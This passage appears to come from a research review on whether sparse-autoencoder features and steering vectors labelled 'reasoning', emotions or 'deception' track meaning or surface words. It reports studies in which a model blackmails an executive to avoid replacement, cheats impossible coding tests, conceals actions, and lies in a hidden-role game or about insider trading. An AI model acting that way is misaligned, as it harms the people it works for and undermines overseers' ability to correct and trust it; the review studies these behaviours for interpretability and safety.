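| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

They summarise these results as minimal changes or degradations, but most of the drops are large. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, and steering with two of the features made the model score below the 25% expected from guessing. Steering at this strength may simply have disrupted the model's output. The experiment did not reproduce the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, but it used a different model and a different method of choosing features, and it tested only one steering strength.

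### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the cue and lose the behaviour. They represent the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ is a cue that appears in every such text, and a is its strength. The vector g contains everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps. It is random and spread evenly over n further directions, all at right angles to v₁ and to one another. Its average squared length is 1, so b sets the scale of the varied part.

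The SAE in this argument is ideal, because it already has all the right directions. It only has to choose a strength z for each direction so as to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

where the columns of W are the directions and λ is the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, the problem can be solved separately for each one. The best choice is to take the true strength and move it towards zero by λ/2, or set it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue loses λ/2 once. The varied part consists of many small strengths, each typically b/√n, and the same deduction removes most or all of each.

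The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part is left, measured by its squared length. The expected share is at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

The quantity u compares the deduction with the typical strength in one direction. If a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.2, the penalty-to-scale ratio λ/b is 0.2. The cue then keeps a strength of 0.9 however many directions there are, but the rest depends heavily on n.

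| Dimensions of the varied part (n) | Typical strength in each | u | Upper limit on the share kept | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.050 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The exact shares, calculated from a formula in the proof, show that the limit is loose. A second theorem covers SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty. If such an SAE keeps ten features and the varied part has 900 dimensions, it recovers at most about 19% of that part.

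The theorem assumes that only the cue stays the same from one piece of reasoning to the next. If a model had a single direction that was active whenever a text changed its plan, whatever the wording, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss a behaviour that has no such common direction, but experiments are needed to show whether reasoning is such a behaviour. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as a motivation for their tests, not as a description of how real SAEs learn.

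### One feature at a time

A model could represent reasoning without having a reasoning feature. The information might be spread over many features, none of which would meet the three conditions alone, or it might take a form that an SAE cannot express as a sum of directions. Ma and colleagues accept both possibilities and limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They also don't dispute that such features can be useful for steering.

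"Reasoning" may be too broad a label. Dividing sweets, planning an essay and noticing a mistake have little in common beyond the style in which a model writes them out, so comparing reasoning with everything else is likely to find features that respond to that style. A narrower comparison can avoid some of this. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 worked answers that earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that earned a low one, so both groups contain written reasoning. However, the groups also differ in how complete their solutions are.

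The length of text that an SAE encodes may also matter. A change of plan involves at least two steps, but a standard SAE reconstructs the activation for one token at a time. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* describes this as a mismatch and encodes whole reasoning steps instead.

### Backtracking without "wait"

Wang and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues' findings as a reason to train SAEs on longer spans of text. They tested whether Mean-Chunk, the SAE that did best in their census of features, could recognise reasoning without the usual words.

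They chose five kinds of reasoning: explaining a cause, planning, backtracking, working out the consequences of an assumption, and extending a pattern from examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each. The researchers used 400 to choose one feature per SAE for each kind of reasoning, and kept the other 100 for the test. They then had the model write two new versions of each test passage. One kept the reasoning and the general topic but avoided the cue words. The other kept the topic and some of the cue words but described different events, in which the reasoning did not occur. For each feature, they set an activity threshold in advance that no more than 5% of 208 unrelated documents exceeded, and counted anything above it as a detection.

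The Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking detected 66% of the passages without cue words. The features from two SAEs that encode single tokens detected under 5%, no better than their rate on unrelated documents. With 100 passages, the 66% has a margin of error of about nine points, which cannot explain the gap. On the original passages, which contained the cue words, one of the token SAEs did best across the five kinds of reasoning, as one would expect if its features relied on those words.

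The test was harder for the token SAEs in one respect, because the versions without cues left out words that had activated them and the versions without reasoning deliberately included such words. Wang and colleagues did not do the same for the words that Mean-Chunk relied on. Its feature might still respond to cues that are less obvious than "wait", such as a broader vocabulary of obstacles and second attempts that includes "blocked", "returned" and "instead". The same language model wrote the passages used to choose the features and those used to test them, so the result may not carry over to human writing.

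Part of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the SAEs. A token SAE counted as detecting backtracking if its feature was active enough on any one token, so a single word could easily trigger it. Wang and colleagues rescored the token SAEs by averaging over 128 tokens. One of them then detected backtracking in the original passages 31 percentage points less often, but correctly rejected passages with cue words and no reasoning 24 points more often.

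The results for all five kinds of reasoning are less dramatic. Wang and colleagues average two figures: the share of reasoning passages without cue words that a feature detects, and the share of passages with cue words but no reasoning that it rejects. A feature that was always or never active would score 50%. The two token SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three versions of a related SAE, which encodes a span and also predicts its neighbour, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

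The findings of the two groups are compatible. The Mean-Chunk feature detected only 66% of the passages without cue words, so it might well have failed the stricter test that Ma and colleagues used. But a feature that detected only the word "wait" would have scored far lower, and a label such as "often detects a change of plan in a passage" would fit the evidence better than "reasoning".

Even that label describes only the text the model processes. The model can process a passage about travellers who change their plans and turn back without changing any plan of its own. The same limit applies to the tests by Ma and colleagues, who defined a reasoning feature by the underlying process but measured its activity on finished texts. Wang and colleagues did steer with 1,000 features from each SAE, and Mean-Chunk's features moved the output towards their labels most effectively. However, each continuation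 was at most 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for a model to try an approach that fails and then switch to another.

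## Emotion vectors: from emotion words to emotional situations

Emotion labels are open to the same doubt as the label "reasoning". If researchers find a feature for sadness using only texts that contain words such as "devastated" or "heartbroken", the feature may only detect such words. Two studies from the spring of 2026 addressed this objection by using texts that convey an emotion without naming it.

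### Grief without the word

For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes that convey emotion only through events and behaviour, without emotion words, stock phrases of sentiment or descriptions of anyone's inner state. In one, a woman sits at a table set for two, opposite a photograph and a small urn, and her coffee has gone cold. There are twelve vignettes for each of eight emotions, spread over three topics. The grief vignettes, for example, cover a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Keeman paired the vignettes with 96 neutral texts on the same topics, and took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from an existing collection for comparison.

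The study covered three open models with one to nine billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Keeman trained probes on the models' activity, copied activity produced by one text into the processing of another, disabled single layers, and tested whether the models represented texts about the same emotion similarly.

The results for the probes are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random text from the group it should detect than to a random text from the other group. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

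| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight, without them | Which of eight, trained with them and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 1B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
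| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 9B, instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |

The probes detected emotion almost perfectly in texts without emotion words, and could already do so in the first 9 to 38% of the layers. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, and scores fell by 1% to 7%, most in the smallest models. Keeman concludes that models detect whether a text is emotional separately from identifying which emotion it conveys, and that only the identification depends partly on emotion words.

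The fall of 1% to 7% applies to new probes that Keeman trained on the vignettes themselves. It shows that information about the emotion is available even when no word names it. But researchers found most earlier emotion features using texts that contained emotion words, so the last column is a better guide to how far to trust those labels. Probes trained on such texts lost 6 to 19 percentage points when Keeman tested them on the vignettes. They relied partly on the emotion words, but much of what they had learned still worked without them.

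The other methods gave less clear results. Disabling one attention layer in the smallest instruction-trained model cut accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes, which suggests that the words offer the model a shortcut. Keeman also copied activity from texts with emotion words into the processing of vignettes, and counted a shift towards the source text's emotion as a success. By this measure, the copying succeeded in up to seven of eight pairs about the same emotion and in all 17 pairs about different emotions. Keeman infers that the activity carries only a general signal that a text is emotional. But activity that always moves a grief vignette towards rage would seem to carry information about rage in particular.

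### One author and three topics

The probes may have achieved perfect scores by detecting an easier difference than emotion. The vignettes are more vivid than their neutral counterparts, so Keeman wrote 24 texts that were just as vivid but described things such as tidal flats and spectrometer calibration. In the one model tested, the probe gave these texts an average 4% probability of being emotional and classified none of them that way. This rules out vividness as the explanation, but nothing is at stake for anyone in the 24 texts, so the probe might still be detecting people in trouble rather than emotion.

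A probe could also recognise topics instead of emotions. Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion resembled one another across topics, and none of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only four vignettes per topic, the tests had a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed, so the results are inconclusive. In four of the six models, texts clustered more by whether they contained emotion words than by emotion.

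The most basic limitation is that one person wrote all the vignettes, and no panel of readers confirmed which emotion each conveys. A probe trained and tested on them could pick up that person's habits, such as putting abandoned objects in scenes of grief. The probes trained on the older collection partly guard against this, because other people wrote those texts.

Keeman (2026) then released a larger test set of 480 texts in *AIPsy-Affect*. It contains 192 vignettes on six topics, a matched neutral text for each, 48 milder vignettes and 48 vivid neutral texts. In one pair, a father looks at papers about his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, his brother has emptied the account in six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the brother helped set it up, and six deposits have gone in. The characters and objects are the same, and the lengths differ by one word.

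These matched pairs show that a feature is not responding to emotion words, but they can't rule out every other verbal cue. A standard tool that scores sentiment by adding up the values of individual words could also distinguish the vignettes from their neutral versions, using words that describe the events, such as "death" and "violations". A more sophisticated classifier rated the vignettes as more emotional than the neutral texts but named the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% for texts with emotion words. Keeman takes this as evidence that the emotions are hard to identify from the situation alone. Without human ratings, it could also mean that some vignettes do not clearly convey the intended emotion.

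### Vectors from 200,000 stories

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model and also tested whether the model's emotion features affect its behaviour. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character feeling each one. It wrote twelve stories for each combination of emotion and topic, with 100 topics such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. Because every emotion appears with every topic, a direction for fear should not simply represent topics associated with fear, such as break-ins or hospitals.

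The instructions barred Claude from using the emotion word or a direct synonym, and required it to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. Keeman lists this study among those whose texts name the emotion, which contradicts the published instructions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had the same model write new stories from the same instructions. In a sample of 300, all but two clearly conveyed the intended emotion, and none used the word for that emotion or an obvious variant.

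To get a vector for each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues ran Claude on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If m_e is the average for emotion e and m is the average over all emotions, the first version of the vector is

v_e = m_e − m

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore also ran the model on neutral dialogues and found the main directions p₁, p₂, … along which its activity varied there, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation. They then removed these directions from each vector:

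v_e − (v_e·p₁)p₁ − (v_e·p₂)p₂ − …

The procedure for deriving emotion vectors resembles the way Venhoff and colleagues derived a direction for backtracking, but the texts used here leave out the most obvious cue, the emotion word itself. The vectors are still connected to emotion words. The "sad" vector makes the tokens "grief" and "tears" more likely, and the "desperate" vector does the same for "urgent" and "bankrupt". We would expect any feature for an emotion to be linked to such words, and the link is a problem only if the feature responds to nothing else.

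### Changing only the dose

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on messages in which a small change in wording changed the meaning. In one, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and all their pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. The two versions differ only in the dose, which is a safe 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other.

At the digit, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, and the difference was greatest at the colon just before the assistant's reply. To produce this result, the model has to combine the number with the name of the drug, despite the message's cheerful tone. Detecting fear words or bodily signs of fear common in fiction, such as a racing heart, would not be enough, because neither message contains any.

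Other pairs of messages gave similar results. In one pair, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in words that are identical in both messages. During the description, the "happy" vector's activity still differed between the two messages in late layers, but the difference had mostly disappeared in early layers. In other pairs, the user says that they are or are not feeling an emotion. At the emotion word, early layers responded to both versions in much the same way, but in late layers the vector's activity fell almost to zero for the negated version. Whether an emotion vector detects words therefore depends on the layer, so a label should specify the layer.

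The dose test shows that the vector responds to danger, but not that it responds to fear, because the user in the message is not afraid.

### Four things "fear" could name

A feature labelled "fear" might respond to the word itself, to a situation that usually frightens people, to the state of a particular character, or to a state the assistant is enacting as it writes. Ordinary frightening stories contain several of these at once, so the invented texts below separate them.

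| Text | Word | Frightening situation | Character's fear | Assistant's enacted fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dictionary gives the origin of "fear" | yes | no | no | no |
| A hiker whistles as he crosses a bridge that is about to collapse | no | yes | no | no |
| A child hides, trembling, from a toy robot | no | no | yes | no |
| An assistant panics over a spelling mistake in its own answer | no | no | no | yes |

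Sofroniew and colleagues' evidence shows that emotion words can't fully explain when the vectors become active, at least in the later layers. The dose test supports the explanation that a vector can respond to a frightening situation, and there is also some evidence that vectors respond to a character's emotional state. In 16 texts, two people felt different emotions and a later sentence referred to both again. When a pronoun referred back to a calm friend, the "calm" vector became active again in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

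For the assistant, the researchers used eight messages in which a suitable reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's. The emotion vectors' activity just before the reply was almost unrelated to their activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11). It predicted their activity during the reply well (r = 0.87), and better than activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The activity had therefore shifted from reflecting the user's emotion to reflecting the tone of the upcoming reply.

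Across these results, the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and to what comes next, rather than continuously tracking how any one person feels. In a test where an assistant called Alex could blackmail an executive, the "desperate" vector rose sharply at an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep an affair secret. It was high again later, when Alex reasoned about its own options. The same vector represented the desperation of two different characters, so a high reading is not enough to tell whose emotion it is.

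The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues that included characters who hid their feelings or talked about something else. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary texts that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers concluded it had probably learned quirks of its training data. They also found separate directions for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker in a conversation. These directions worked the same way when the human and the assistant were replaced with two unnamed people, so the researchers found no emotion features reserved for the assistant. A lasting state might still exist in a form these methods miss, such as information the model looks up from earlier text when it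 needs it.

None of these researchers uses Panofsky's levels, but the four readings can be placed on them. The word is a cue. A situation that frightens most people has surface meaning, as does a mood that shows in someone's posture. A particular character's feeling on a particular occasion is contextual meaning. The Tylenol message has contextual meaning of the unintended kind, since the user means to report relief but unknowingly reveals a danger.

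### Preferences, blackmail and impossible tests

A vector could track emotional situations closely without affecting what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues first looked for effects on preferences. They listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had Claude choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the same kind of rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector lower (r = −0.74).

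They then steered with 35 of the vectors while the model read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity steered with "blissful" about 77% of the time over one that had the same score before steering, and an activity steered with "hostile" about 15% of the time. Across the 35 vectors, each vector's steering effect closely matched its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). Steering that only disrupted the model would not produce this pattern. The steering may have made an activity seem more pleasant as described, which would affect how the model reads the options as much as what it prefers.

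The effects on misconduct are more striking. In one version of the blackmail test, Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the earlier version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
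|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so negative emotion alone doesn't explain the effect. Strong steering towards "angry" also reduced it, but only because the assistant told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

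In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the numbers in the tests. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In the transcript the researchers examine, the model steered towards "desperate" wrote in a composed tone and showed no sign of desperation.

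Strengthening the "desperate" vector changed the model's conduct in the way that desperation might change a person's, without changing its vocabulary. This matters for the label because a vector that worked only by promoting words such as "desperate" and "urgent" should have made those words appear. The evidence comes from only a few published transcripts, however, and steering away from "calm" did produce capital letters and outbursts.

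### Replications in open models

Outside researchers have repeated parts of these experiments on open models, and most have concentrated on how the vectors are arranged. In Claude, the main direction of variation among the 171 vectors correlates with how pleasant people rate the emotions (r = 0.81), and the second with how intense they rate them (0.66). Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 in the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, although the second held only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found correlations for pleasantness of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The correlation for intensity depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with stories by one model and no more than 0.21 with stories by the other.

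This arrangement is weak evidence about meaning. Hollowell repeated the analysis on the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to each token before any layer processes the text, and found much of the same structure, including a correlation of 0.48 for pleasantness. Words can therefore have an emotional geometry without any context. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and treat the geometry as a sanity check.

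Hollowell's results on ordinary text are more informative. For each emotion, Hollowell took the 20 documents that activated its vector most, 3,420 in all. Only 148 contained the emotion word, and the vector peaked on that word in only nine of them. A detector for the emotion's name would peak there far more often. But the vectors often peaked on uninformative tokens, such as punctuation or the digit in an anonymised name, and 16 vectors for varieties of fear repeatedly peaked in the same passages. Hollowell likens the fear group to a single detector of racing hearts. In Gemma, then, the label "frightened" may be too precise, and words for physical symptoms could explain part of the vectors' activity. Hollowell did not repeat the dose test or the steering experiments, which would help to settle this.

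In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion directions have a causal effect in two much smaller models, using eight directions derived from labelled online comments. They removed these directions while the models classified tweets as positive or negative, then did the same with random directions matched for how much they changed the activations. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones, by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 1.1 in the other. With film reviews, the extra loss was under 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism". Their models and task are too different from Anthropic's for these results to count against the blackmail results, but the study shows how much of an apparent effect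 can come from disturbing a model in any direction.

### Emotions, situations and experience

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They state that the results do not imply any subjective experience, and that the mechanisms may be quite unlike those of human emotion. For example, they point out that a person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the vectors change to match the sentence.

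Psychologists and philosophers have questioned the word "functional". In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) compare the claim with what emotions do in living things and ask what it would take for Claude's to serve the same functions. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) examines the vectors as one of three candidates for what might play the role of pleasure and pain in language models. Whether the model can feel anything makes little difference to a feature's label, because a feature can represent fear in a novel either way.

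*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) challenges the labels more directly. It suggests that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being under observation, and that the vectors look emotional because people describe such situations in emotional language. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, the "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck on a task and fell once it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. Steering with either "paranoid", an emotion, or "perfectionist", a character trait, made the model more cautious about destructive actions. In another case, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

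The wrong proof is poor evidence against emotions, since people are often satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe are correct. The similar effects of "paranoid" and "perfectionist" are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that both vectors act through something broader, such as attention to risk. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model concealed its actions. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with SAE features, but its published results did not analyse them with emotion vectors. If the SAE features were active and the emotion vectors were not, monitoring emotions would miss some dangerous behaviour.

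Even if Peiris is right, the vectors are not word detectors. A situation with few options left can involve an eviction notice, a failing program or a dose of Tylenol, and a feature that responds to all of these is responding to more than vocabulary. The emotion labels are better supported than the label "reasoning", whose features often responded to a few inserted words and failed to respond when the same reasoning was paraphrased. The label "desperate" is still too short, and the evidence better fits "circumstances in which a person would typically be desperate, when they bear on the next part of the text".

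To find out whether the vector also represents the emotion itself, researchers would need texts in which two people face the same circumstances and react differently. For example, two tenants with the same savings and prospects could receive the same eviction notice, with only their behaviour showing that one is frantic and the other is not. If one had nowhere to go and the other already had a new house, their situations would differ as well as their feelings.

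## Features labelled "deception": text about lying and the act of lying

A lie can have the same wording as an honest statement. "I am a Liberal" is true when a Liberal says it and a lie when a secret Fascist says it to win votes. A news report about a fraud or a sermon against perjury mentions deception, but its author may be honest. A feature labelled "deception" could respond to all such texts without ever responding to a lie.

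Whether a statement is a lie depends first on what the speaker believes. An AI lies if it states something it believes to be false, according to a definition that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) traces to the philosopher Don Fallis. The blog series *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* therefore separates untruthful answers, which conflict with the facts, from dishonest ones, which conflict with the model's own beliefs. A misinformed model can be honest but untruthful. A commenter on *a problem to solve before building a deception detector* describes a case in between, a speaker who says whatever the listener wants to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true.

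Deception also requires an intention to mislead someone. An actor who says "I am the king" says something false but deceives nobody. Anthropic points out in a 2026 post on lie detectors that a model can also conceal a great deal without saying anything false. Deception therefore depends on intended contextual meaning, though unusually the speaker needs the audience to miss the intention. Gombrich's rule that a work means what its maker intended would be hard to avoid here, because misleading someone by accident is a mistake rather than deception.

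In 2024, Anthropic described features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for secrecy, manipulation, and biding time while hiding one's strength. These features responded to text on those subjects, and steering with safety-related features changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. But Anthropic warned readers not to conclude much from the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on novels and court reports will presumably represent deception somehow. Anthropic thought it more important to study when the features become active.

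### The Slug who said it was a Snail

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, checked whether features labelled "deception" were active while models lied. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which three Liberals try to keep a hidden Fascist Leader from becoming president. The model plays the Leader. It receives an invented record of five rounds and the start of a sixth, in which the other players nominate it and two ask directly which party it belongs to. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

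The researchers then examined Google's Gemma 2 using a public set of SAEs whose features a language model had labelled. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only one of the features they expected to respond, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

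Some of these labels may be correct. "Misinformation in news contexts" describes a kind of text, and a feature that matched it perfectly should be inactive when a player claims to be a Liberal. "Deception and manipulation" is harder to defend. The prompt describes the game as one of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so even a detector for the word "deception" should have responded somewhere. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report the features' activity separately for the prompt and the speech. Separate results would have shown whether any of the features responded to talk of deception but not to the lie.

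Part of the material was also unsuitable for the question because Gemma was processing another model's lies, not producing its own. This material consisted of GPT-4's reports from an earlier study, in which it acted as a stockbroker and hid its insider trading from its managers. A cleaner test would give a model the same speech twice and change only the line that assigns its role, much as the Tylenol messages changed only the dose.

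The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an SAE from Goodfire, and a version of the game in which Snails and Slugs replaced the political parties. The researchers adjusted more than 100 features by hand, including many with labels about deception, on a scale from −1 to +1. The model, secretly the leader of the Slugs, still said it was a Snail even with a deception feature at its minimum. With a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", it lied at both ends of the scale. By contrast, turning down "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

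The comparison with bananas is uneven because the researchers judged the bananas feature by whether a topic disappeared, and the deception features by whether an act stopped. To treat both alike, they would have had to check whether suppressing a deception feature stops the model from talking about deception. If it does, the feature controls its topic just as well as the bananas feature does, and the label is wrong only if someone takes it to mean that the model is deceiving.

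There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie, but it also made the model's writing barely coherent. Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. The label doesn't suggest this effect, so someone looking for a feature that makes a model confess would be unlikely to search for it. Only "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when the prompt did not otherwise lead it to.

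DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and several weaknesses justify this. They had no research budget, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. They relied on the existing labels without studying what each feature responds to in ordinary text. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so lying was close to following instructions, in a game whose players expect to be lied to. The researchers acknowledge that a feature essential to lying might also be essential to playing the game at all. In that case, some of the settings that made the model incoherent may have suppressed the right feature.

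DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted a Llama model's responses by whether the model made the trade, found the trade but didn't make it, or did anything else, which they counted as refusal. In plots of overall SAE activity, the responses that made the trade formed separate clusters from the refusals. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe this as separating deceptive from compliant behaviour, but a model can make an illegal trade without lying to anyone. When they looked up the features that differed most in a smaller Llama model, the labels were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels suggest that the clusters reflect the difference between placing an order and declining to place one.

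### Turning down "deception" and asking about consciousness

A second study used the same Llama model and the same company's SAE, but its conclusion depends on the labels being right. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told models to focus on their own focusing and keep feeding the output back into the input. The models were then much more likely to say they were having an experience. To test whether this was role-play, Berg and colleagues steered Llama with features whose labels mention deception or role-play, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After giving it the same instructions, they asked whether it was conscious at that moment and told it to answer as honestly as possible.

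In each trial, Berg and colleagues weakened or strengthened two to four of these features at random. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with weakened features and 16% of the 50 with strengthened features. They argue that if the claims of experience were role-play, strengthening role-play and deception should have produced more of them. It produced fewer, so they suggest that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences. Berg and colleagues do not claim that current models are conscious.

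The argument works only if the features represent the model's own dishonesty, because weakening them should then make the model more honest and its answers more trustworthy. If the features represent stories about impostors, weakening them gives no evidence about which answer is sincere.

In the first of three checks, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering after other prompts, which asked for a history of Rome, asked for ideas about consciousness, or gave no preparation. Neither weakening nor strengthening the features produced claims of experience, so the steering does not produce such claims by itself.

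The second check used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's answers scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features weakened and 0.20 with them strengthened, and weakening gave the higher score in 28 of 29 categories. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features track honesty in general. But TruthfulQA measures whether answers are factually correct, not whether they match what the model believes. The language model that judged the answers could choose only "truthful" or "deceptive", so an honest mistake counted as deception. The comparison also lacks a score for the unsteered model. Strengthening the features may simply have damaged the model's answers, and a comparison with random features would help to rule this out.

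Companies train models to deny being conscious, so weakening the features might merely undo that training. As a third check, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to prompts for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. Average scores stayed between 1.00 and 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, and were never higher with the features weakened than with them strengthened. This is good evidence that the steering does not disable safety training as a whole, but it could still weaken a narrower trained response, such as the stock statement that an AI has no feelings.

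### Three readings of the same features

The published answers could be explained without assuming that the features represent honesty. When the features were strengthened, the model called itself a machine designed "to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". A feature that promotes text about pretence would produce such sentences, which count as denials when the question is about consciousness. When the features were weakened, the model wrote short answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", which follow the earlier instruction to stay focused on the present.

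*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) proposes that the features may instead track compliance with post-training. If so, weakening them would change what the model believes about itself rather than reveal a belief it had been hiding.

| What the features might track | Why weakening them could lead to more claims of experience | What would count against this reading |
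|---|---|---|
| Statements the model believes to be false | It stops denying an experience it believes it has | Its other lies continue |
| Compliance with training to deny consciousness | It stops giving the standard denial | Answers unrelated to that training change as much |
| Text about pretence and personas | It stops describing its awareness as an illusion | The features are inactive in stories about impostors |

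There is some evidence against the first reading. One of Berg and colleagues' features is labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a feature with the same label to both extremes, and the model still lied about being a Snail. Both studies used the same model and SAE provider, so this is very probably the same feature. It is hard to see how it could control the model's honesty about consciousness but not about being a Snail. However, DeLeeuw and colleagues used stronger steering and few trials, and Berg and colleagues did not test their features on a deliberate lie. The TruthfulQA result is the main difficulty for the second reading, if it holds up against an unsteered model.

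Kaiser and Enderby also tested the models' denials directly. They trained classifiers on a model's activity while it answered questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some training examples, they told the model always to say yes or always to say no, so that the classifiers could learn to distinguish the true answer from the one the model was about to give. They then asked roughly 50 questions about consciousness. When the questions were about itself, Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.16, and the most reliable classifier gave it 0.09. When the questions were about humans, both averages were 0.98. When the researchers forced the model to say yes, this classifier still indicated no.

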